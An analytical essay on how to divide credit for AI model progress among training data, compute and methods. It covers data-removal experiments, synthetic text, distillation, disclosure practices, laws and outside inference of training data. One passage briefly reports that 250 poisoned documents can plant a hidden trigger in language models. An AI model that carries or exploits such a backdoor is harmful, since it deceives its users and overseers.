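Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.12 trillion tokens of human text, and later trains one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, a quarter more. The Chinchilla law with the refitted constants predicts that the loss falls from 2.08 to 1.97. A model trained on no text would do no better than guessing evenly among the tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.8 with the tokenizer that Mohri and colleagues used.

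| Quantity | Change considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Remove all the text | Loss rises by about 8.8 |
| Marginal value | Remove a random tenth of the text | Loss rises by 0.003 |
| Growth share | Undo the growth from 1.12 to 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.006 of the 0.106 improvement, or 6% |

All three results describe the same model. It owes everything to human writing in the sense of dependence, even though human writing had little to do with its recent improvement, which is what growth share measures. If the corpus had stayed the same size, the growth share would have been zero and the dependence no smaller. The growth share could even be negative if publishers withdrew text while the models improved for other reasons.

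The marginal value of data also depends on which portion is removed. A random tenth of the web resembles the other nine tenths, so a model can learn most of the same things without it. Removing every page about medicine might delete less text but harm the model's performance more.

### Removing part of the human text

Since mid-2023, more and more publishers have used robots.txt files to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a model loses if its developer respects these requests. They took the FineWeb-Edu corpus and removed the pages of every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens of the reduced one.

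The model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 over ten benchmarks, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. The lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where the model without the sites scored 57.5, the model with them scored 52.2, and guessing scores 50. On the other nine benchmarks, the model without the sites was 0.3 points behind on average. Both average differences are too small to mean much. On a separate set of factual questions, however, the model without the sites did worse with facts from tables and lists and with deliberately misleading claims.

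The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4 per cent of the remaining tokens. The average was 42.6, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think that other sites had supplied the same information, often by republishing the articles. In the full corpus, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 consecutive words with a page from the *New York Times* site. Removing the blocked sites lowered this to 0.267 per cent, so about three quarters of the overlap remained.

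Both models in this experiment processed 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the missing ones. The result therefore estimates the marginal value of those sites when plenty of similar text is available, and shows that they were easy to replace. A developer already using all the text it could find would have to repeat pages or train on fewer tokens, and might be hurt more by losing the sites.

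Specialist text seems harder to replace. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical pages. Adding those pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Unrelated additions also moved some scores by about a point, and a smaller version of the experiment found no clear benefit, so the evidence that leaving out these pages harms medical knowledge is suggestive at best. The evidence on newspaper knowledge is weaker still. Leaving out the blocked sites cut the score on 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles from 28.9 to 27.5 per cent, but each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

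Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) removed much more in *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte corpus built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text, such as research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and video transcripts. They left out text written by language models because its legal status is unclear. In a controlled comparison, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Their filtered mixture gave the best scores on MMLU and ARC, which test school and academic knowledge. FineWeb, which is not restricted by licence, did best on most of the other benchmarks. Their mixture was clearly worse on everyday situations and common sense, probably because it contains few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sports.

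This is also an estimate of marginal value with replacement, since other human writing replaced the missing text. It provides almost no information about dependence on human writing, because people wrote nearly all of both corpora.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of the mixture. It beat older models of the same size and token count, including the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. These comparisons are less informative about data because the newer model also had a newer training recipe. Openly licensed text also runs short in larger runs. The 1-trillion-token run already repeated some sources about six times, and a second run of 2 trillion tokens repeated some 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either model on most tests. Matching that token count would take 36 passes through the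 1-trillion-token mixture. Unlicensed text may therefore be very valuable in a large run even if it is nearly dispensable for academic questions in a small one.

Researchers had done little to follow up these pretraining experiments by late 2026. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile, but its purpose was to reduce copyright risk. The cleanest recent removal test is a fine-tuning comparison, planned in advance, in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026). It compared training on 2,657 articles with training on only the 1,431 that had permissive licences, without replacing the missing articles. Removing 46 per cent of the articles lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.1, a measurable but modest loss on this one narrow task.

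Some developers have removed text by date. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest models of its kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Talkie needs 41 per cent more bits to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it. This figure alone doesn't show the effect of missing almost a century of writing, because Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is 2023, needs 42 per cent more for text from after its own cutoff. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train a matching model on modern text and test both models on the same documents.

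None of these experiments estimates how much of AI progress came from human text. They compare corpora with and without some of the text, but don't measure how much human text developers added between two generations of models, or how much that addition helped.

### Distillation in the accounts

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, whose teacher was BERT, a language model from 2018. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

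If a study counts only the student's compute, distillation made training about 33 times as efficient. But DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took 103 per cent of the compute used for BERT alone, so someone who needs just one model saves no training compute. If ten students of the same size share one teacher, each student's share is a tenth of the teacher's compute plus its own 3 per cent, and the saving is about 7.7-fold. The method's measured efficiency therefore depends on how many students share a teacher, which is not a property of the method.

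The human text is just as easy to miss. BERT, the teacher model, had learned from books and Wikipedia, and its outputs passed some of that on to the student model. A study that records only the student's training examples leaves out the people who wrote those books and articles.

Distillation also helps the most capable models less than its effect on small models suggests. Ho points out that it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but doesn't by itself raise the level the developer can reach with its largest budget. Its main effect may be on the cost of using AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, because small models improve whenever the models they learn from do.

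Synthetic pretraining text raises the same accounting problem on a larger scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of computer code. If all of it went into the mix, machines wrote more than 40 per cent of its tokens.

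However, most of this text is based on existing writing. DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models rephrase them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson. Many of the facts in a rephrased page come from its human author, but the wording comes from the model, which learned to write from other people's text. Counting the page as either "synthetic" or "human" therefore leaves out part of how it was made.

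Generating the text also takes compute. The model activates 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule its training took about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At two operations per parameter for each token, a generator with 8 billion parameters would need 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, a tenth as much as the training run. A generator with 70 billion parameters would need 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, almost as much as the training run. Processing the original pages would add to both figures. Training the generator also took compute, about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a model like Llama 3 8B, although that training serves many other users too.

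In small experiments, generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. At the chip speed assumed earlier for H100s, each run takes between four and five GPU-days. Generating the synthetic half took 8 GPU-days in the most efficient case and more than 15 GPU-months in the least efficient. A compute-equivalent gain based only on the training runs would leave out this work, which would make it badly misleading unless the developer planned to reuse the text many times.

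Better methods are greatly reducing the compute needed to generate synthetic text. FinePhrase, the corpus that came out of these experiments, has 486 billion synthetic tokens and took about 14,700 GPU-hours to generate with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Replacing human text with machine-written text

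Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of such replacement, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new "textbooks" from outlines. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of text from the Pile.

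Rephrased text alone was no better than original web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in the longer runs. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30 per cent. A generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion gave no further benefit.

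The speedup came from data, but it is hard to divide the credit between the people who wrote the web text and the model that rephrased it. The web text was unfiltered, and rephrasing cleans up poor pages, so a good filter might have achieved some of the same improvement. Kang and colleagues did not include a filtered corpus in the main comparison. People also wrote the pages that were rephrased, so the result doesn't imply that a third of the human contribution was unnecessary.

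Niklaus and colleagues started from better text, pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5, and had a small model rewrite each page in one of four formats. They then trained models either on the rewrites alone or on an equal mixture of rewrites and original pages. The models' scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
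|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

A model trained only on the original pages scored 11.82, so all four formats beat the pages they came from. Because the source pages were of the same kind throughout, the difference comes from the rewriting and whatever the generator added. It is probably too large to be luck, since repeating runs with different random seeds changed scores by less than half a point. But part of it may come from preparing the model for the tests. The biggest improvements were on school science questions and reading comprehension, while scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell below those of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline. Adding original web pages helped restore those two scores.

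The quality of the human text being rewritten mattered little when the other half of the corpus was good. Niklaus and colleagues had the generator rewrite the pages with the lowest educational scores as tutorials, then mixed the tutorials in equal parts with high-scoring originals. A model trained on this mix scored 12.99, better than one trained only on the high-scoring pages. Rewriting can therefore turn human text that a filter would discard into useful training data. A study that compared only the finished corpora would probably attribute the improvement to better data and not show that the source pages were worse.

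The best share of synthetic text in these experiments was 60 to 80 per cent, about twice what Kang and colleagues found. The different tests probably explain much of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks that reward question answering. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), whose method does not rely on distillation, reports even lower shares. In its runs of 1 trillion tokens, the best share rose from about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. Kang and colleagues saw the opposite for question-and-answer text, whose best share fell as models and budgets grew, so there is no reason to expect one share to be best for all models.

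Training a student model entirely on synthetic text shows how well it can do without direct contact with human text. It doesn't measure the student's dependence on human writing, because the generator was trained on a great deal of it and usually works from a human-written page as well. To measure that dependence, researchers would have to remove human writing from the generator's training too, which would leave them without a generator.

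Experiments with a fixed human corpus are better for measuring what machine writing adds. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) keeps the real documents fixed, increases the number of times a generator rewrites each one, and trains models with 300 million parameters on the result for as long as it helps. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives models with up to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the human text recommended under the Chinchilla ratio, and uses synthetic text to help them learn more from it. Even in these designs, an outside generator can bring in facts from its own training corpus. One way to check for this would be to use a generator trained only on the same fixed documents.

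### Tracing outputs to training documents

Researchers can also try to estimate which documents a finished model relied on, without removing text and training again. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how each document changes the model's parameters, and they assign a document influence over an answer if that change makes the answer more likely. This takes far less compute than retraining, but Fan and colleagues chose to retrain because gradient-based estimates can be inaccurate and a change in loss doesn't reliably predict a change in benchmark scores.

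Adding up each document's estimated influence gives the wrong total when documents repeat each other, even if every estimate is exact. Suppose 100 pages state the same fact, and a model learns it if it is trained on any one of them. Removing one page changes nothing, so each page has an influence of zero, and the influences add up to zero. Yet removing all 100 pages would prevent the model from learning the fact.

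The Shapley value would give each page a hundredth of the credit, and the shares would add up correctly. But calculating it exactly means considering every subset of the pages, and 100 pages have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets. Researchers could reduce the problem by treating all the copies as one group, but they would first have to find them. When Fan and colleagues tried to remove publishers, many copies remained on other sites.

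Equal shares may also misrepresent what people contributed. If one journalist discovered the fact and 99 sites copied it, each copy gets as much credit as the original report, although none of the copies would exist without it. Influence estimates assign credit to documents in a corpus, so they can't be used to identify who first supplied the information. Synthetic text makes this worse, because when a model learns a fact from a machine-rephrased page, the estimate credits only that page and not the text it was based on.

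### What developers pay for data

Developers' budgets are another indirect measure. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and software checks the results. This spending shows that the companies expect data to help, but prices are a poor guide to how much it helps.

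A buyer pays no more than it expects the data to be worth, so the price is at best a lower limit on the expected benefit. Suppose a company pays $10 million for expert-written problems that save it $100 million in compute. If the experts doubled their fees, the company would spend twice as much on data and the model would be no better. If a rival then bought similar problems just to keep up, total spending would rise again, with little effect on what the best models can do.

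Prices are even more misleading for web text. Developers have used most of it without paying the people who wrote it, and Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying them at conservatively low wages would cost billions of dollars. Measured by spending, a relatively small number of expert answers would account for nearly all of data's contribution, and the web text a language model depends on most would account for almost none. A price is more informative about the marginal value of data to one buyer at one time, and is a poor guide to how much a model depends on that data. Spending figures show data's share of growth only if each extra dollar buys the same improvement.

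### Tasks, graders and starting models

The results of reinforcement learning can't be credited to a single supplier, because it needs tasks, a grader that can check the answers, and a starting model good enough to solve some of the tasks and earn rewards. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had already thought of it.

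Suppose the three together raise a score from 40 to 60, and the whole gain disappears if any of them is missing. Crediting each with the 20 points lost when it is removed would assign 60 points in total for an improvement of 20. The Shapley value would again just split the credit equally.

People may have contributed to the tasks, the grader and the starting model. Experts can write the tasks, or a model can generate them. The grader may be a program with an answer key that a person prepared, or another language model. The starting model has learned from human text, and perhaps also from a larger model. If a developer replaced the experts' tasks with machine-written ones and the score fell from 60 to 57, the experts' marginal value would be 3 points, even though the full 20-point gain depends on having tasks of some kind.

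## What developers do not disclose about training data

Measuring what the experts' tasks added in that example would require knowing which tasks they wrote and retraining the model without them. Only developers can do this for the leading models, and they publish very little about their data. Everyone else has to work with small models and public corpora, or with the few figures companies release.

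### What an attribution needs

Dividing the improvement between two models among compute, recipe and data takes at least six kinds of information about each model.

| Information | What it helps to separate | What outsiders can usually learn about a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale from everything else | A rough estimate, from chips and training time |
| Distinct tokens and number of passes | New text from repeated text | Almost nothing |
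| Mixture of sources | General improvement from preparation for tests | Hints about broad categories, such as code |
| Human and synthetic shares | What people wrote from what models wrote | Almost nothing |
| Filtering | Better selection from new writing | That the developer filtered the text somehow |
| Post-training data | New tasks from new learning methods | Reported spending, but rarely amounts |

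Compute is the easiest to estimate when a developer publishes its chips and hours. DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips. The speed assumed earlier for the similar H100 implies a total of 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The two estimates differ by about 17 per cent, which is small compared with the fivefold annual growth in compute.

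Outsiders have to guess how many chips and hours went into training closed models, and their guesses may be far off. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes post-training. A reply there notes that the largest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

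Even an exact compute figure would not show how much of the compute went into a larger model and how much into training on more text, or how many of the tokens were distinct.

### From GPT-3's table to current system cards

OpenAI used to publish much of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists GPT-3's five sources of text, with the size of each, its weight in the training mixture and the number of passes. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the mixture. Training used less than half of the 410 billion tokens available from that source, but went through Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens 3.4 times. The paper's figures imply that a little under a fifth of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 processed were repeats.

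In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

More recent documents are longer but hardly more informative about data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject. It lists public information from the internet, information that OpenAI gets through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". It also mentions "rigorous filtering". It gives no token counts or shares, and doesn't list machine-written text as a separate source. OpenAI does give precise figures elsewhere in the card, such as its estimate that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs will comply with the company's harassment policy.

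Developers who release their models for download usually disclose the total number of training tokens, such as 36 trillion for Qwen3, and sometimes a few other details. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a mixture of roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. These categories describe topics, so they don't show how much of the mathematics came from textbooks, web forums or a language model. The account of Trinity Large, which reports 8 trillion synthetic tokens, is unusually complete.

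A few projects publish everything. For its OLMo models, Ai2 releases the training text, the code, the training logs and copies of the model saved during training. Anyone with enough chips could train each of two OLMo generations on the other's data and measure how much the newer corpus added. The results would explain only OLMo's progress, though, and a nonprofit with a limited budget may improve its models for different reasons than OpenAI or Google does.

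In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it is weak evidence that any given developer became more secretive. Wan, Klyman and colleagues, who compiled the index, found companies most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens after release, which is good evidence that data is among the things developers least like to discuss.

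### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the reason companies state most openly for withholding information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses and admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. McCandlish likewise said that publishing compute figures had a competitive downside, but decided that the subject had become important enough to justify it.

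The same concern limits what outside reviewers can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff access to confidential material and kept the right to redact it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

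Copyright is another likely reason, although companies seldom say so. A list of sources can become evidence in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer in that position has little to gain from disclosing which books it used, even if it believes training on them was lawful.

Security is a weaker but real reason for withholding details. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A detailed list of the sites a developer crawls would help an attacker decide where to put such documents. This is a reason to withhold the addresses, but not totals or percentages.

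### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Legislators wrote them mainly for copyright holders and consumers, and the required disclosures reflect that.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for these summaries, on which developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Trinity Large, with 17 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, both fall in the top band, so a developer can double its corpus without changing its answer. For crawled text, the developer lists the top tenth of domains by amount of content. For synthetic data, it names the models used to generate the text but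 need not disclose how much they generated. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the number of data points (a general range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, how it cleaned them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. A developer can truthfully say that it used synthetic data whether they make up 1 per cent or 90 per cent of its corpus. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

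Neither law requires developers to disclose the weight of each source in the mixture, the number of passes over the data, or the results of any experiment. A developer can therefore comply with both while researchers still cannot tell whether its newest model improved because of more text, better text or a better training recipe. The European domain lists could still help. Fan and colleagues had to assume that a developer would use every site in FineWeb-Edu that its crawler could reach. With an actual list of the sites a company used, researchers could remove those sites from a training set and measure how much performance a small model loses without them.

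### OpenAI's perplexity series

The figures that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 are among the most revealing that a leading company has released about its pretraining. OpenAI at least measured all 13 base models on the same text, a fixed set from its codebase that it had kept out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who analysed the series for METR, found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Thirteen models are not many for estimating two slopes and a breakpoint. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's researchers also give a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

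So something in OpenAI's pretraining changed, but the chart doesn't show what. It plots loss against date and leaves out training compute, token counts and data mixtures. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare transparency and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Lowering the reducible part of the loss by 10 per cent takes about 3.1 times the effective compute, based on the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern transformers. A developer could get that factor from more operations, better text or a better training method, and the loss would be the same in each case.

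*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) puts the loss of GPT-4.5 at about 0.876, compared with 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. A drop of that size would take about 15 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, or two months at the pace since February 2026. The cause is fairly clear, because GPT-4.5 was a larger model. But Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5, a later model, has a similar loss. OpenAI's training data or methods must have improved a good deal in between if GPT-5.5 took much less compute to train, but neither need have improved if it took as much. Training compute figures for both models would settle which is the case.

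The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public information already explains most of the break. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, the company could quickly train larger models with compute it already had. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is certainly right.

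If gw is right, the slope since February greatly overstates how fast OpenAI was making discoveries. The two fitted lines fall by an average of about 0.06 a year from early 2024 to November 2026, less than three times the earlier rate. Data could still have contributed substantially to the break. Two years of stored research could include better filtering, synthetic text and algorithms, and the larger runs probably also used more text.

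Some of the break may also come from the test. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. He also mentions a concern that the series doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. That could distort comparisons between GPT-4 and its successors, but it is unlikely to explain a break that came in 2026.

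Ord's other objection is that recent models train with more focus on code, which could lower a loss measured on code without making the models better at much else. Ivanov considers this objection largely answered because code and web text gave nearly the same results for open-weight models. But Ivanov was estimating how capability rises when loss stays constant, and that estimate can't show whether OpenAI put more code into its corpus in early 2026.

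OpenAI could easily settle this point by running the same 13 models on ordinary web pages written after their training data ended. If the loss on web pages departs from its trend in the same place, extra code is not the main cause. If it stays on trend, the original break mostly reflects a change in the data mixture. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a neutral test text for all the leading companies.

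One reason to want that check is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in the losses. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores in the years when the loss hardly moved. A corpus with more code would also produce a sharp fall in loss on code without a matching jump in general capability. The published figures fit both explanations.

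### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic replied twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to models the company had not released. Since Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, a reader can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

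In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical pretraining losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with GPT-4o and o3, the gain probably came from post-training rather than pretraining, and only Anthropic knows how much of it was due to new tasks.

With McCandlish's statement about compute, outsiders now have a loss curve, capability scores and an upper limit on compute for most of the year's Claude models. That is more than they had in November, and it makes it less plausible that progress came simply from ever-larger training runs. McCandlish concluded that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms. This is the familiar division of progress into compute and algorithms, and a reader can't tell whether "algorithms" includes the work of Anthropic's data teams, though it very likely does.

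Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes three figures for companies to publish regularly: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company allocates its compute. None of them covers training data. They are sensible choices for Anthropic's purpose, which is to judge whether AI development is getting out of control, but someone who wants to know what would happen if good text ran out would need other figures.

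### Working it out from outside

Researchers have tried to recover the missing information from the models themselves. The most successful method uses the tokenizer, which many developers publish. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects what was common in that sample. For example, a sample with a lot of computer code produces early merges for runs of spaces.

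Hayase, Liu and colleagues used this in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) to estimate the mix of text a tokenizer was trained on. They counted how often each pair occurs in example texts from each category, such as English, Russian or Python. They then looked for the proportions under which every merge would have been the most frequent pair when it was made. The method was very accurate for tokenizers whose mixtures they knew. For published tokenizers, it indicated that GPT-4o's was trained on text that was 39 per cent non-English and GPT-3.5's on text that was about 60 per cent code.

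These are percentages of the tokenizer's sample, however, and a developer may train the model on quite a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by extending one of OpenAI's, so most of its merges reflect OpenAI's choices. Patel and Han used GPT-2's tokenizer for every model in their grid, so nobody could tell from the tokenizer whether a model was trained on OpenWebText or UltraFineWeb, although the change of corpus made a difference of a factor of 12. The method works for languages and broad types of text but can barely detect differences in quality.

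Another approach is to test whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than comparable text from elsewhere, so an unusually low loss on a document suggests that it was in the corpus. Researchers score such tests by the chance that they rate a document from the corpus as more likely to be training data than one from outside it. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

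Membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a document was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), tried several on the Pythia models, whose corpus is public, and found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. When a model is trained with few passes over a large corpus, any one document leaves only a faint trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger test, which requires training many additional models for comparison, and still got an AUC below 0.7 under realistic conditions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

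Some earlier tests seemed to do better, but Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that the comparisons were often unfair. The documents from outside the corpus tended to be newer than those inside it, so one could tell them apart by dates and topics without using the model.

A weak test of whether a document was in the training corpus can still help estimate how much of a source a developer used. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of documents that were in the corpus and 30 per cent of those that weren't. If it flags 45 per cent of a newspaper's articles, about half of them were probably in the corpus. With thousands of articles, the random errors mostly cancel. But the calculation requires knowing both rates for that newspaper and that model, and measuring them requires articles already known to be in or out of the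 corpus. For a closed model, hardly anyone outside the company knows which articles those are.

Even if the method worked, it would show only that half of the newspaper's articles were in the corpus. It would not show how many times the model saw them, how much weight they had in the training mixture, or how much worse the model would be without them. That last effect may be close to zero, as Fan and colleagues found with news publishers.

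The loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which shift when the corpus changes, are more promising because they relate the text to what a model can do. But using them requires measuring a base model's loss on texts the researcher chooses. Ivanov could do this for 19 models with downloadable weights. Companies with closed models generally sell access only to the finished model, whose predictions post-training has changed. Here too, a few more columns in OpenAI's series would help more than new methods from outside researchers.

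### The smallest useful disclosure

Companies have reasons to protect most of the information needed to separate the contribution of data from those of compute and algorithms. The result is much less sensitive, and companies could calculate it themselves and publish only that.

Davidson asked for something close to this in November 2026, to judge whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. He uses invented numbers to describe two ways a company could measure its progress. In 2025 it trains its best model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, the gain is about 3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a model with only the 2025 budget, then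 ask how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the gain is 2.5. This second figure leaves out any benefit that appears only with the larger budget.

In both versions, "methods" can include a new corpus as well as a new recipe. If the company made two extra runs on the 2025 budget, one updating only the corpus and the other only the recipe, it could publish three ratios. Suppose the new corpus alone is worth a factor of 1.6, the new recipe alone 1.4, and the two together 2.0. Using the Shapley value on a logarithmic scale, readers could then calculate that data accounts for about 60 per cent of the joint gain. They could also see that the improvements overlap, because 2.0 is less than 1.6 × 1.4, which is 2.24.

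To interpret the ratios, readers would need to know the compute budget, at least to the nearest power of ten, because both gains may change with scale. They would also need results for both a set of benchmarks and loss on a shared text that no company controls, because data's share depends so much on the test.

Such a disclosure would put a company at some disadvantage. A rival that learned most of the company's gains came from data might move money from algorithms to data. But it would not learn which data to buy or how to filter them, and Pachocki and McCandlish have already released figures that reveal more about where their companies stand. The ratios would also not include titles that copyright holders could look for or web addresses that attackers could target.

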